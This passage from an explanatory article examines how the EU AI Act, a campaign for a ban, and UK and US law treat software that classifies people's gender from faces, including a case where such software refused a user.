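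The judges also did not have to consider a cisgender woman whom the software refuses. The Act's definition of gender identity covers appearance and is not limited to transgender people, so she might have a claim too. If the software made more errors on darker-skinned women, the refusal could also raise questions about race discrimination, which this case did not address.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, defines biometric categorisation as using AI to assign people to categories based on biometric data, such as facial images. The Act's introductory recitals give sex as an example of a category. Classifying gender from a face or voice can therefore count as biometric categorisation, but guessing it from a name does not, because a name is not biometric data.

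The definition excludes a feature that is only a minor part of another commercial service and technically necessary for it. One example in the recitals is a filter that analyses a shopper's face or body to show how a product would look on them.

| Rule on biometric categorisation | Does it cover gender classification? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring certain sensitive traits | No | 2 February 2025 |
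| Duty to inform people | Yes, with exceptions | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Unclear | 2 December 2027 |

The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list doesn't include sex, gender or gender identity, so this ban doesn't prevent companies from selling software that infers a person's gender from their face.

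It is less clear whether gender classification counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" characteristics. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law, which suggests that this entry covers gender classification. But the recital that explains the entry refers to the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the EU's data protection regulation, and that list includes neither sex nor gender. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its text, so either reading is possible.

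A gender classifier could also be high-risk because of where a company uses it. The Act separately lists many recruitment systems as high-risk, for example, so a classifier in one of them could fall under the stricter rules even if classifying gender were not high-risk in itself.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in 2026. The checks for bias could reveal unequal error rates like those reported in Gender Shades, but they might miss errors on transgender people, because the data may not identify them.

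Organisations that use biometric categorisation already have to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, with an exception for some legally authorised systems for dealing with crime. For example, a shop with an advertising screen that classifies passers-by would have to tell them. The notice does not itself give them a right to refuse, though data protection law may.

### The campaign for a ban

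Access Now and allied groups, including the LGBT+ organisation All Out, campaigned for the EU to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act adopted much of the proposed ban on recognising sexual orientation, but not the ban on recognising gender.

Access Now says companies and governments use such software in shops, at airport check-in terminals and on some social media platforms. It warns of severe consequences for people whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth, and of serious harm if police in countries with anti-LGBT+ laws used the technology. The danger from police use is greatest for software that claims to detect sexual orientation, but a gender classifier could also expose someone if its label conflicted with their identity documents.

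Under a general ban, regulators would not have to decide which uses were harmful, and people would not have to discover that a system had misclassified them before they could complain. A ban would also address Keyes's objection to assigning people a gender without asking them.

The main argument against a general ban is that it would cover uses with very different risks. It could prevent studies of how often women appear in pictures, or stop an app from describing people in photographs to blind users. A mistake in a count of shoppers is also much less serious for the people classified than a mistake by a system that decides whether to unlock a door.

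Exceptions could solve part of this problem. The Act's ban on inferring race and other sensitive traits exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully obtained biometric datasets, and lawmakers could write a similar exception for gender. But general-purpose vision-language models would still be difficult to cover, because their ordinary descriptions of people can include gender even if no one has built a gender classifier.

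Quaresmini and Zanotti make a narrower proposal, which would prohibit gender classification where it decides who can use a service or receive a benefit. This would stop the most consequential uses while allowing research and statistics, although advertising screens could still classify people without their consent. It would also have prevented Giggle from using Kairos's software to screen users. But a rule that applied only to software would not have stopped Grover from removing Tickle after looking at her selfie.

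### Rules in the UK and the United States

Neither the UK nor the US federal government appears to have a law specifically about automated gender classification. General laws on discrimination and personal data apply instead, and they can lead to different results.

In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "woman" and "sex" in Britain's Equality Act refer to biological sex. The Act also protects trans people from discrimination because of gender reassignment, but it allows some single-sex services to exclude them where this is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A British women-only app might therefore have a defence that did not help Giggle.

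A face classifier would still be a poor way to apply the British definition. The services in the Instagram audit labelled most photographs tagged #transwoman as "female", so a similar check would probably admit most trans women. It could also refuse cisgender women, who are women under both countries' laws.

Some of the most relevant rules in the United States come from individual states. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue companies that do not. Companies have disputed whether the law covers software that analyses a face but cannot identify the person. Where the law applies, it requires consent to the scan but does not require a classifier to be accurate or to offer more than two genders.
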